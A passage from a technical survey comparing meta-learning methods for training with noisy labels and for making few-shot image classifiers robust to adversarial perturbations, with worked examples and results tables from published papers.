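*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) replies that Zhai and colleagues assume positive weights and leave out the influence of the clean set. It analyses an algorithm in which each weight starts at ½, carries over from one iteration to the next, and stays between 0 and 1. This algorithm differs from Meta-Weight-Net and from learning to reweight, which starts each weight from zero at every iteration.

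The theorem covers very wide, fully connected networks trained with a squared loss on two classes, coded +1 and −1. The network must initially predict zero for every input. Its learning rate must be small, and the step size for the example weights must grow as the learning rate shrinks. The most demanding assumption is that the network's kernel K(x, x′) is larger than some positive γ for every pair of inputs from the same class and smaller than −γ for every pair from different classes. K(x, x′) is the dot product of the gradients of the network's outputs for x and x′, taken before training.

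Let u be a prediction minus its label. To a close approximation, the weight of noisy example i changes in proportion to

uᵢ × Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)uⱼ,

where the sum runs over the clean set. The theorem describes three phases.

- *Alignment.* All predictions start at zero, so each u is just minus the label. The expression is then positive for correctly labelled examples and negative for mislabelled ones. Their weights move apart until they reach 1 and 0. This takes fewer steps with a larger clean set or a larger γ.
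- *Filtering.* The mislabelled examples stay at zero while the network fits the correct ones, and the error on the clean set falls.
- *Post-filtering.* Once the clean error is small, the sum is small too. Approximation errors can then outweigh it, and nothing guarantees that the weights of mislabelled examples stay at zero.

Suppose the clean set has one example from each class, and K is 0.5 for the same class and −0.5 for different classes. A mislabelled example has true label +1 and given label −1. At the start, its u is +1 and the sum is 0.5 × (−1) + (−0.5) × 1 = −1, so the signal is −1 and its weight falls quickly. Late in training, the network predicts 0.99 for the positive class and −0.99 for the negative one. The mislabelled example's u is now 1.99, but the sum is only −0.01, so the signal is about −0.02. An error of +0.05 would then raise the weight.

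This answers the earlier objection only while the weights of mislabelled examples stay at zero. If they become positive in the last phase and training continues, the theorem does not rule out the network memorizing the wrong labels. In an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, the weights of mislabelled images did drift away from zero late in training, though only slightly and slowly.

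The kernel assumption also makes the problem much easier than in practice. It implies that, for any input, the sum of K(x, xⱼ) times the clean labels has the same sign as the true label, so the clean set could classify every training example correctly before any training, and the noisy data would hardly be needed. On real photographs, a small clean set is far too little, as the 46.6% on CIFAR-10 shows. The assumption also rules out the rare group from the table near the start of this section, because it requires every correctly labelled example to resemble the clean examples of its class.

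Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that the assumption can be loosened somewhat. For instance, the boundary between same-class and different-class similarities need not be zero, provided that the errors on the clean set roughly cancel out. Plots for the digits support this looser assumption. The theorem's conditions are still too strong to guarantee success on a real data set, so it is probably best read as an explanation of how filtering works and why it fades.

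### Weighting by similarity, without a trial step

If similarity to the clean set mostly determines the weights, an algorithm can measure that similarity directly. Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with a method they call feature-based reweighting (FBR).

1. Take the features from the network's second-to-last layer, and subtract the clean set's average features from them.
2. Compute the dot product of each noisy image's features with those of every clean image, and average the results by class.
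3. Subtract the second-highest class average, so that only the most similar class keeps a positive average.
4. Add the similarities to clean images that share the noisy image's label, and subtract a fraction of the similarities to the others.
5. Raise or lower the weight according to the total, keep it between 0 and 1, and train on the weighted loss.

Suppose an image's average similarities are 0.9 to cats, 0.2 to dogs and −1.1 to trucks. Step 3 changes them to 0.7, 0 and −1.3. The suggested fraction for three classes is ½, so the total for the label "dog" is 0 − ½ × 0.7 − ½ × (−1.3) = 0.3. The totals for "cat" and "truck" are 1.35 and −1.65. The image therefore loses weight if its label is "truck" but gains weight if its label is "dog", even though it looks more like a cat. These totals are 1.5 times the original similarities, because the subtraction in step 3 cancels out with this fraction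 and a balanced clean set. Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest changing the fraction during training, and step 3 affects the totals once the fraction differs from its starting value.

FBR needs no second derivatives, and its main computation is one matrix multiplication per batch. Its signal doesn't contain the errors on the clean set, so it doesn't have to fade once the network has fitted those examples. But a correctly labelled image from a rare group can lose weight if it doesn't resemble the clean images of its class.

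The next table compares FBR with Meta-Weight-Net. FBR used a clean set of 2,000 images. In the class-dependent tests, the wrong labels for each class all came from one similar class, such as "car" for trucks.

| Data and noise | Meta-Weight-Net, last epoch | Meta-Weight-Net, best epoch | FBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 20% | 85.8 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, random 50% | 74.5 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
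| CIFAR-10, class-dependent 40% | 77.8 | 88.6 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100, random 20% | 63.0 | 67.5 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100, random 50% | 46.5 | 58.2 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-100, class-dependent 40% | 45.3 | 53.4 | 73.2 |

Meta-Weight-Net lost between 4.5 and 11.7 points from its best epoch to its last, as one would expect if the network memorized wrong labels late in training. The figures don't show whether the drop occurred because its weights never reach zero or because the signal from the clean set faded. FBR's lead over Meta-Weight-Net's best epoch is small on CIFAR-10 and much larger on CIFAR-100, where it reaches 20 points with class-dependent noise. A version of FBR that uses the network's kernel instead of the features did about equally well.

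FBR also did well on human labeling errors. On the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, it scored 85.6%, compared with 83.8% for the best competing method. On human labels for CIFAR-100, it scored 64.7%, compared with 61.2%. On Clothing1M, it scored 74.2% and the best competitor 73.3%, though most of these competitors don't use a clean set.

These results support the idea that resemblance to clean examples can expose wrong labels, but they weaken the case for learning the weights through a trial step. FBR, which has no inner loop to differentiate through, beat Meta-Weight-Net in all six tests.

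## Whether the gains against label noise hold up

Methods that learn to weight or correct noisy labels usually rely on a set of examples with clean labels, and the most obvious way to use it is to train on it.

### Training on the clean set directly

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared direct training with methods for weakly supervised text tasks, in which simple rules such as keyword matches supply labels that are easy to produce but unreliable. The eight English data sets cover topics, sentiment, question types, relations between entities, and names. Every method started from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The methods included learning to reweight, Meta Label Correction, and COSINE, in which the model learns partly from its own predictions.

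The benchmark supplies between 178 and 12,000 clean validation examples per data set. Fine-tuning on these alone beat every method in almost all cases. People who resort to labelling data with rules rarely have that many clean labels, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller clean sets, using COSINE, one of the strongest methods.

- With fewer than five clean examples per class, COSINE did better than direct fine-tuning.
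- With ten per class, a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA beat COSINE on three of the four text-classification tasks. The relation tasks often needed 10 to 20 per class.
- On names, direct fine-tuning needed 50 clean sentences to win on one data set and 400 on the other. Even 400 is only 0.3% of the number of noisy sentences COSINE used.

A fairer test gives every method both noisy and clean data. The simplest baseline fine-tunes on the noisy labels and then on the clean ones. Zhu and colleagues added the same second stage, fine-tuning on clean labels, to learning to reweight and COSINE. With five clean examples per class (or 50 sentences for named-entity recognition), the baseline was comparable to or better than both methods on all eight data sets. Learning to reweight gained little from the second stage and got worse on two data sets, perhaps because it had already learned most of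 what it could from the clean set. With 50 clean examples per class, adding the noisy data improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight data sets, compared with fine-tuning on the clean examples alone.

Pretraining explains much of this. Early in fine-tuning on the noisy labels, RoBERTa predicted the true labels better than the rules did. Versions pretrained on one million or ten million words, rather than the original 100 billion, fitted the rules' mistakes sooner. The second stage worked best when about half the clean examples contradicted the rules, and much worse when more than 70% agreed with them.

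Meta Label Correction averaged 85.3% on AG news topics with 400 clean labels and about 120,000 noisy ones, while Zhu and colleagues cite a prompting method that reached 85.9% with four labelled examples in total. Meta Label Correction's average includes noise rates of up to 100%, so it understates what the method can do at realistic rates. But Zheng and colleagues didn't run a baseline on the clean labels alone, because earlier papers had found such baselines weaker.

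The results differ for image networks that start from random weights. On CIFAR-10, training on 1,000 clean images alone performed far worse than using learned example weights. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Decoupled Meta Label Purifier* (2023) reports that adding the clean images to the training data of DivideMix, a strong method described below, brought only a marginal improvement, while labels corrected by a meta-learner brought a significant one. The case for meta-learning is therefore stronger when the clean set is too small to teach the task and no pretrained model compensates. Zhu and colleagues express a similar reservation about languages that lack strong pretrained models.

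### Methods that need no clean set

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) uses no clean set. It relies on the tendency of networks to fit correct labels before wrong ones, which gives mislabelled examples a higher loss for part of training.

1. Fit a mixture of two distributions to the training losses, one for low losses and one for high losses.
2. Keep the labels of examples that probably belong to the low-loss group, and treat the rest as unlabelled images.
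3. Train on both groups with a semi-supervised method, which refines the labels it kept and guesses the missing ones.
4. Do this with two networks at once. Each trains on the division made by the other, so that neither keeps confirming its own mistakes.

Suppose 60% of the examples belong to a low-loss group with a mean loss of 0.3, the rest belong to a high-loss group with a mean of 2.1, and losses in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. An example with a loss of 1.0 then has about an 86% chance of belonging to the low-loss group. Meta-Weight-Net needs the clean set to learn how to weight examples by their loss, whereas DivideMix infers this from the distribution of losses. DivideMix can misclassify a correct label on an unusual image as noise, in which case it discards the label but still trains on the image.

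Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly compare Meta-Weight-Net with methods that need no clean set, all using a ResNet-34. Co-teaching trains two networks that pick low-loss examples for each other, and FINE selects examples whose features fit the main pattern of their labelled class. Meta-Weight-Net had 2,000 clean images. Accuracies are in percent, and the Meta-Weight-Net column shows its best epoch.

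| Data and noise | ERM | Co-teaching | FINE | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 20% | 87.0 | 89.3 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10, random 50% | 78.2 | 83.3 | 87.3 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent 40% | 85.0 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100, random 20% | 58.7 | 63.4 | 70.3 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-100, random 50% | 42.5 | 49.1 | 64.2 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-100, class-dependent 40% | 42.7 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 53.4 |

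FINE won five of the six tests by up to 8.3 points, without using any trusted labels. At its last epoch, Meta-Weight-Net was less accurate than ERM in all three CIFAR-10 tests, for example 74.5% against 78.2% with 50% random noise, so its gains there depend on knowing when to stop training.

### Labels from people and from the web

Artificial noise makes these comparisons easy to control, but it differs from the mistakes people make. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which pair the original images with labels from human annotators. It also created artificial labels with the same rates of confusion between classes, so that any difference in accuracy would come from which images people mislabel. The difference was less obvious on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and one method, ELR, did slightly better with the human labels. Artificial noise with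 matched confusion rates is therefore a reasonable substitute for human noise when testing some methods, but not all.

DivideMix and ELR+, an extended version of ELR, beat all other methods on CIFAR-100N by a large margin. Both train two networks and blend pairs of images, so some of their lead may come from stronger training in general. Still, DivideMix is missing from the tables in which feature-based reweighting beats its competitors on human labels and on Clothing1M, even though Zhang and colleagues (2025) list it as a Clothing1M comparison.

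Meta-learning does better on noisy labels from the web. *Faster Meta Update Strategy for Noise-Robust Deep Learning* (2021) describes a method that computes the outer update faster and guides training with a validation set that is itself noisy. On WebVision, a collection of web images, the method had a higher top-1 accuracy than DivideMix. It also beat all the baselines on a version of mini-ImageNet with natural web noise, with the images shrunk from 84 to 32 pixels a side to suit the baselines' code.

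The table collects results on the shopping images of Clothing1M. CORES² is another method that selects examples without a clean set.

| Method | Clean images used to steer training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 68.9 |
| FINE | None | 72.9 |
| CORES² | None | 73.2 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 7,000 | 73.7 |
| Faster meta update | None | 74.4 |
| Meta Label Correction | 50,000 | 75.8 |

The papers don't all train on the same part of the data, so differences of a point or less between their results mean little. But at least 5.5 of the 6.9 points between the first row and the last seem achievable without clean images. The faster meta update is a meta-learning method, so the results are stronger evidence against needing a clean set than against meta-learning.

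### Small, unbalanced and noisy clean sets

Ren and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that even a small clean set can be useful. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, accuracy usually improved little beyond about 30 clean examples per class, or about 200 clean sentences for named-entity recognition.

Imbalance can do more damage, as the formula of Zhang and colleagues (2025) shows. The formula multiplies an example's own error by a similarity-weighted sum of the clean examples' errors. Suppose similarity is 0.6 within a class and 0.4 between classes, the network predicts zero for everything at the start of training, and an image from the negative class is correctly labelled.

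- With five clean examples of each class, the sum is 5 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.4 = 1. The image gains weight, as it should.
- With nine positive clean examples and one negative, the sum is 0.6 − 9 × 0.4 = −3, so the image loses weight. If its label were wrongly positive, it would gain weight instead.

The unbalanced clean set favours examples with the majority label because all the similarities share a positive offset, which cancels only when the classes are balanced.

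Random errors in the clean set are less harmful. With two classes, each wrong label contributes with the opposite sign, so an error rate ρ multiplies the expected signal by 1 − 2ρ. With 20% wrong labels, the expected signal keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. A noisy validation set can also still be useful for ranking models. With ten classes and 40% random noise, models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% score about 49% and 54% on the noisy labels, provided their mistakes are unrelated to the label errors.

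That condition fails when the same process produces the training and validation labels. When Zhu and colleagues labeled the validation set with the same rules as the training set, every method barely beat the rules, and choosing settings on that set worked no better than choosing them at random. A model that copies a rule's mistakes scores perfectly on labels produced by that rule. The success of the faster meta update with noisy validation data therefore may not extend to labels with systematic errors.

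### A loss learned on one problem and reused on others

Clean labels from another data set can help if the outer loop learns something that transfers. In the doctoral thesis *Meta-learning to Optimise*, Gao (2023) learned a loss function on small image problems and then used it on new data sets and networks without needing another clean set.

The loss is a fourth-order polynomial in each class's predicted probability and label, summed over the classes. An evolutionary search finds its parameters. There are only 12, which limits how closely the loss can fit the problems used to learn it.

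1. Draw a set of candidate losses from a normal distribution over the 12 numbers.
2. Train networks from start to finish on noisy labels with each candidate.
3. Score each candidate by its networks' average accuracy on clean validation data.
4. Move the distribution toward the best candidates, and repeat.

The search doesn't differentiate through training, so it can score a loss by the final network instead of by one trial step. Gao learned one version of the loss on MNIST digits with three small networks, and another on three data sets with one small network. Varying the networks and data sets together took too much computation.

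The table shows results with a ResNet-18 on three data sets. The search used neither this type of network nor these data sets. "Best alternative" is the highest score among 11 other robust losses, and the loss that achieves it often changes. All networks were trained without early stopping. Accuracy is in percent.

| Data and noise | Cross-entropy | Best alternative | Learned with several networks | Learned with several data sets |
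|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, random 80% | 21.9 | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| USPS digits, random 80% | 57.1 | 79.5 | 68.8 | 70.2 |
| CIFAR-100, random 80% | 8.9 | 12.0 | 14.9 | 13.4 |
| FashionMNIST, class-dependent 40% | 58.7 | 77.5 | 89.2 | 88.2 |
| USPS digits, class-dependent 40% | 73.8 | 84.7 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-100, class-dependent 40% | 44.1 | 45.8 | 44.5 | 31.5 |

The learned losses transferred well to FashionMNIST and USPS, which have ten classes, like every data set used in the search. They transferred worst to CIFAR-100 with class-dependent noise, where one scored 12.6 points below ordinary cross-entropy. The larger number of classes may be the reason, though CIFAR-100 differs in other ways too.

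Early stopping removes much of the learned loss's advantage. Gao also used noisy validation labels to tune the leading losses and choose when to stop training, which anyone with noisy data can do. With class-dependent noise on FashionMNIST, early stopping raised accuracy with cross-entropy from 58.7% to 87.9%, but barely changed it with the loss learned using several networks, from 89.2% to 89.4%. That loss still had the best average rank for both types of noise, but its main benefit seems to be that the user doesn't need to know when to stop.

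This is consistent with Gao's explanation of how the loss works. If a network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.01, cross-entropy has a slope of −100, so a wrong label has a large effect on a confident network. The learned loss reduces this effect. It also reaches its minimum before the prediction becomes fully certain, so training pushes the network less toward memorizing labels.

On Clothing1M, a ResNet-18 reached 66.9% with cross-entropy and between 68.9% and 70.1% with the four learned losses. JoCoR, a more complicated method that uses several networks, reached 69.8%. The learned losses transferred somewhat from artificial to natural noise, but without clean test data, a user couldn't have known which of the four to pick. Gao also notes that the search assumes a known type and rate of noise, and that the shape of the learned loss varies with both, so a new type of noise may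 require a new search.

For domain shift, Gao learned a similar loss on rotated digits, this time with gradients, using a theorem that avoids backpropagating through the whole training run. He reports that the loss clearly outperforms cross-entropy on DomainBed. Learning a loss once and reusing it may therefore help with more than label noise.

### The price in computation

Learning to reweight roughly triples the time of every training run. Zhu and colleagues likewise say that it and COSINE use far more computation than their two-stage baseline. In the time learning to reweight takes, a developer could train about three ordinary networks with different settings and choose among them on the clean set.

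Gao's search takes much more computation, but it only has to be run once. One of his learning curves runs for 200 rounds over three data sets. If each round tried ten losses, the search would train 6,000 networks. The resulting loss then takes about as much computation to use as cross-entropy. Learning a loss for one particular data set loses this benefit, because nobody else reuses the result of the search.

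Feature-based reweighting avoids both overheads. With 2,000 clean images and 512 features, comparing one noisy image with the whole clean set takes about a million multiplications, a tiny fraction of what a ResNet-34 needs to process the image. The method also computes the clean images' features once per epoch, which adds about 4% to the number of images that pass through the network.

### Wrong preferences between responses

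The data used to train reward models for language models also contains label noise, because people sometimes choose the worse of two responses. Random mistakes shrink the difference between the two scores without changing which response ranks higher. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A. Under the usual logistic loss, the ideal score difference is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 20% of the recorded choices flip at random, A wins only 74% of the time and the difference falls to about 1.05, which still ranks A first. If annotators instead favour longer responses regardless of quality, the recorded majority can be wrong, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

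A small set of carefully checked choices could expose such a bias, whether it is used to weight the other pairs or to fine-tune the model directly. Reward models usually start from large pretrained language models, so training them resembles the text tasks of Zhu and colleagues more than CIFAR-10. A weighting method would therefore need to outperform fine-tuning on the noisy choices and then on the checked ones, although Zhu and colleagues did not test preferences. Weighting is also difficult here because the 10% who prefer B may not be mistaken, and treating every minority choice as noise would then erase a real difference of opinion.

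### One wrong label among five

Label errors matter more in few-shot tasks because the support set is too small for them to cancel out. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, 41% of classes with five examples contain at least one error, and so do 93% of 5-way 5-shot tasks.

A prototypical network with two classes and one feature, which equals −1 for class A and +1 for class B, should place the boundary at 0. If one of the five examples labelled A really belongs to B, A's prototype moves to −0.6 and the boundary to 0.2. With 500 examples per class and a 10% chance that each label is wrong, the prototypes would move to about −0.8 and +0.8, but the boundary would stay near 0. At that error rate, the boundary is typically off by about 0.19 with five examples per class and by about 0.019 with 500.

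Using the median of each class instead of the mean would keep A's prototype at −1 even if two of its five labels were wrong. An outer loop could also learn to discount outliers if the practice tasks had label errors in their support sets and correct labels in their query sets. But a learner that discounts outliers will also discount correctly labelled examples that look unusual, and on an unfamiliar kind of image it has little basis for telling these from mislabelled ones. No rule that only compares examples within a class can help when each class has just one example.

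Fine-tuning every layer is also risky, because a network with millions of parameters can fit all 25 labels exactly, including the wrong ones. Fine-tuning outperformed meta-learners on unfamiliar images in tests that added no errors to the support sets, and its lead might shrink if some labels were wrong.

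## Training few-shot learners against adversarial inputs

An attacker can reduce a few-shot learner's accuracy to zero even if every label in its support set is correct. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) tested three ordinary meta-learners with clean accuracies of 70% to 78% on 5-way 5-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet. The learners adapted to clean support images, and a 20-step PGD attack then changed each pixel value of the query images by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range. All three learners fell to 0% accuracy.

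That is far worse than the 20% expected from guessing. A learner that gave every image the same label would also score 20%, and no attack could lower its score. A robust accuracy near 20% is therefore weak evidence that a learner can recognize anything under attack.

Making only the adaptation step more robust did not help much. MetaOpt, one of the three learners, fits a classifier with a wide margin between the support examples of different classes, yet it also scored 0%. Goldblum and colleagues also tried using *adversarial training*, which replaces training images with attacked versions, during MAML's adaptation to the support set. This raised robust accuracy from 0.03% to 1.55% but lowered clean accuracy from 60.3% to 32.5%.

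A toy example shows why a remedy should not rely on the support set. Suppose a network computes two features, whose averages are (1, 2) for class A and (−1, −2) for class B, and an attacker can change the first feature by up to 0.5 and the second by up to 3. The attacker can then move a class A image from (1, 2) to (0.5, −1), which is closer to B's average. A nearest-prototype rule that used only the first feature would still choose A. But in the clean support images, the second feature looks better because it separates the classes more widely, and nothing in those images shows how far an attacker can move it.

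### Adversarial querying

Goldblum and colleagues' method, adversarial querying (AQ), lets the outer loop discover which features are fragile. Each iteration has four steps.

1. Draw a task with clean support and query images.
2. Adapt the parameters θ to the support set S, giving θ′ = A(θ, S). The procedure A can come from any meta-learner.
3. Hold θ′ fixed and alter the query images within ε to raise the adapted learner's loss.
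4. Compute the loss on the altered images, and change θ to lower it, differentiating through the adaptation in step 2.

The objective is to minimize, over θ, the average over tasks of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(A(θ, S); x + δ, y),

where x is a query image, y is its label and δ is the alteration. In the toy example, relying on the second feature would produce a high loss in step 4, so the outer loop would learn to shrink it. When the learner later meets a new task, it adapts to clean support images in the usual way and doesn't need to compute any attacks.

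Adversarial querying (AQ) makes training slower because each attack step requires another gradient computation. Goldblum and colleagues found that AQ multiplied the time per epoch by 1.4 for ProtoNet, 2.7 for R2D2 and 4.7 for MetaOpt.

Attacking the query images makes the training loss match the intended use, in which a learner adapts to clean examples and then classifies attacked ones. Attacking only the support images would instead train the learner to classify clean images after adapting to attacked ones. Attacking both doubles the number of attacks to compute and brought little benefit. With MAML on 5-shot mini-ImageNet, it gave 30.0% clean and 22.6% robust accuracy, compared with 33.5% and 23.1% for AQ, which attacks only the queries. On Omniglot's handwritten characters, attacking both gave only 77.7% robust accuracy after ordinary adaptation, compared with 95.9% for AQ, and needed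 adversarial training during adaptation to reach similar accuracy. Attacking both was slightly more accurate only on 1-shot mini-ImageNet, where both methods were close to 20%.

### The first results and their price

The table gives accuracy in percent on 5-shot mini-ImageNet under the 20-step attack. ADML is an earlier robust variant of MAML. The other rows use R2D2, whose features stay fixed during adaptation. In the transfer row, the network first learned all the training classes together through adversarial training, without practice tasks.

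| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meta-training | 73.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, then transfer | 39.1 | 25.3 |
| ADML | 47.8 | 18.5 |
| Adversarial querying | 57.9 | 31.5 |

AQ beats transfer and ADML on both clean and robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is about 15 points lower than that of ordinary meta-training. An attack still cuts its accuracy by nearly half, so it remains far from secure. With one example per class, R2D2 trained with AQ had a robust accuracy of 20.6%, and ProtoNet and MetaOpt scored below 19%. AQ did better on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100, where R2D2's robust accuracy was 32.3% with one example per class and 44.8% with five.

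The toy example suggests why robustness can reduce clean accuracy: the fragile feature is informative, so a learner that ignores it makes more mistakes on ordinary images. If each feature varies around its class average with a standard deviation of 1, using both features would give about 99% clean accuracy but only 25% accuracy under attack. Dropping the fragile feature would lower clean accuracy to 84% and raise accuracy under attack to 69%.

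Goldblum and colleagues tried to control this trade-off with TRADES, a loss that combines clean accuracy with a penalty for predictions that change under attack. With a moderate penalty, R2D2's robust accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet was 32.3%, up from 31.5% with AQ, but its clean accuracy fell from 57.9% to 51.5%. Doubling the penalty lowered robust accuracy to 22.0% and clean accuracy to 34.3%.

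### Why ADML looked stronger at first

*Adversarial Meta-Learning* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2018) introduced ADML. For each task, ADML takes two separate inner steps, one on attacked support images and one on clean ones. The outer loop then evaluates the learner adapted to attacked images on clean queries, and the learner adapted to clean images on attacked queries. AQ uses only the second pairing.

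In its original test on 5-shot mini-ImageNet, ADML scored 59.4% on clean images and 57.0% on attacked ones. The attack was the single-step fast gradient sign method with ε = 2, presumably on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. This was a lenient test, since even undefended MAML kept 36.7% accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues later reimplemented ADML and tested it against a stronger attack, 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255, which reduced undefended MAML to 0.03%. ADML scored 18.5% under this attack. The perturbation size, attack algorithm and implementation all differed between the two tests, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to ADML's lower score.

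Part of AQ's lead over ADML in the table also comes from R2D2. When AQ used MAML, as ADML does, its robust accuracy was 4.6 points higher than ADML's, but its clean accuracy was 14.3 points lower. MAML seems to suit AQ poorly because it updates all its layers on a handful of clean images. Adapting only the last layer raised clean accuracy from 33.5% to 40.1% and robust accuracy from 23.1% to 25.2%.

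### Which loop should practise the attack

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, studied whether robust training belongs in MAML's inner loop, its outer loop or both. Their objective adds an adversarial loss to the ordinary loss in each loop, with weight γ_in in the inner loop and γ_out in the outer loop. Adversarial querying (AQ) corresponds to γ_in = 0 and an infinitely large γ_out, so its outer loop ignores clean query images.

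Using an adversarial loss in both loops gave nearly the same robust accuracy as using it only in the outer loop. Adding adversarial training when adapting to a new task also made little difference, raising robust accuracy from 22.9% to 23.5% and lowering clean accuracy from 40.9% to 39.6%. Both findings agree with those of Goldblum and colleagues. Robustness seems to lie mostly in features the outer loop has already learned, and a few clean examples are enough to build a classifier on them.

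Keeping the clean loss in the outer loop mattered more. The next table gives percent accuracy on 1-shot mini-ImageNet with a four-layer network. The attacks used ε = 2/255, a quarter of the size used in Goldblum and colleagues' tests, so the robust accuracies aren't comparable with theirs.

| Method | Clean | Robust | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 43.6 | 3.2 | 42 |
| AQ | 29.6 | 24.9 | 52 |
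| Robust MAML | 40.9 | 22.9 | 54 |
| Robust MAML, single-step attacks in training | 40.8 | 23.0 | 44 |
| Robust MAML with contrastive loss | 38.6 | 26.8 | – |

Robust MAML's clean accuracy is 11 points higher than AQ's, and its robust accuracy is two points lower. This would be a good trade-off for most uses, since most images reaching a classifier have not been attacked. Training with single-step attacks saved ten minutes per epoch, with almost no loss of accuracy under multi-step attacks. The contrastive loss in the last row pulls together the features of different versions of an image, including its attacked version. It was the only variant here to beat AQ on both clean and robust accuracy.

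This comparison combines adversarial querying (AQ) with MAML, the method with which it performed worst in the earlier tests. AQ with R2D2 reached 37.9% clean accuracy on the same kind of task, even though it was trained against alterations four times as large, but it also used a different network. The advantage of robust MAML over AQ in general is therefore less certain than it appears from the table.

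### Ordinary adversarial training as a rival

Goldblum and colleagues reported that AQ was far more robust than transfer from an adversarially trained network. Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022) challenged this in *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*. They trained a network on all the base classes with ordinary adversarial training, froze its features, and fitted a small classifier to the clean support images of each new task. They also made two additions to this procedure.

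- *Weight averaging.* As in ERM++, the final feature extractor uses parameters averaged over training.
- *Calibrated centroids.* For each support example with features z, the method finds the two closest averages of base classes, b₁ and b₂, and uses (z + b₁ + b₂)/3 in place of z. It then averages the results for each new class and assigns a query to the most similar average.

A single support image may be unusual for its class. Calibration reduces that image's weight to one third when estimating the new class's average, and takes the other two thirds from the averages of familiar classes, which are computed from hundreds of images. The drawback is that this moves the estimate toward the familiar classes, which helps only if they resemble the new one.

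The table shows results on 5-shot mini-ImageNet with ε = 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

| Network | AQ | Transfer, linear classifier | Transfer, calibrated centroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.3 / 32.2 | 61.4 / 30.6 | 61.3 / 33.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 62.4 / 33.6 | 72.1 / 32.3 | 70.1 / 35.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 56.7 / 17.8 | 57.5 / 27.9 | 58.6 / 32.2 |

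With a linear classifier, transfer learning was slightly less robust than adversarial querying (AQ) on the two ResNets but had higher clean accuracy. With calibrated centroids, it outperformed AQ on both measures for all three networks. AQ did especially badly on DenseNet-121, and Subramanya and Pirsiavash say that combining meta-learning with PGD training was difficult to scale. In their test on bird species, calibrated transfer had 44.3% robust accuracy and AQ had 37.1%.

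AQ keeps some of its original advantage in these figures. With ResNet-18 and neither weight averaging nor calibrated centroids, transfer reached 28.0% robust accuracy, 4.2 points less than AQ. Weight averaging added 2.7 points and calibrated centroids another 2.8. Both take little compute, and AQ apparently used neither, so the experiment doesn't show how AQ would perform with them. It does show that the original transfer baseline was weak. Goldblum and colleagues, who did no hyperparameter search, reported 39.1% clean accuracy for transfer with R2D2, about 20 points less than Subramanya and Pirsiavash's simplest version achieved with a larger network.

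The challenge to AQ is less convincing on CIFAR-FS, where AQ's best published result is still higher than calibrated transfer's. With five examples per class, calibrated transfer reached 39.1% robust accuracy, compared with the 34.2% that Subramanya and Pirsiavash measured for AQ. But Goldblum and colleagues had reported 44.8% for AQ with R2D2 and 40.1% with ProtoNet, under an attack with the same number of steps and the same ε, though the networks differed.

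Transfer generally did better than robust MAML. In 1-shot tests on mini-ImageNet with Wang and colleagues' (2021) attack settings, calibrated transfer had a robust accuracy of 30.8% with the four-layer network, compared with 26.8% for the best robust MAML. The gap was wider with a ResNet-18, where the accuracies were 35.6% and 21.5%. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS with the four-layer network, however, robust MAML with the contrastive loss was about one percentage point ahead.

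Transfer is a simple method, but it saves only a little computation. On a WideResNet-28-10, total training took about 90 hours for transfer and 100 for AQ. Transfer took 0.36 hours per epoch and AQ took 1.7, but transfer ran for 250 epochs and AQ for 60. Transfer's main practical advantage is that it can use any improvement in ordinary adversarial training without adapting it to a meta-learner.

Methods that improve ordinary few-shot accuracy can damage robustness, regardless of how the features were trained. One method generates artificial features for each new class and fits a classifier to them. Without weight averaging, it raised 1-shot clean accuracy from 41.4% to 43.7% but cut 5-shot robust accuracy from 28.0% to 14.0%. Subramanya and Pirsiavash suspect that the classifier overfits to the clean artificial features. Adversarial versions of these features are hard to make because the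 features don't correspond to actual images.

### Stronger attacks and a suspicious result

Accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so Goldblum and colleagues tested AQ with further attacks. Running PGD from 20 random starting points lowered its robust accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet from 31.5% to 30.3%. They also tried attacks computed on another network, which can expose a defence that works only by making its own gradients useless to an attacker. AQ's accuracy against these transferred attacks was 59.7% on 5-shot CIFAR-FS. The direct attack lowered accuracy more, as expected if AQ's gradients are informative.

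Small differences between these tests are unreliable. On CIFAR-FS, AQ scored 46.6% against an attack with 20 starting points and 44.8% against an attack with one, even though adding starting points cannot weaken an attack if everything else stays the same. The two figures probably come from different runs or samples of test images.

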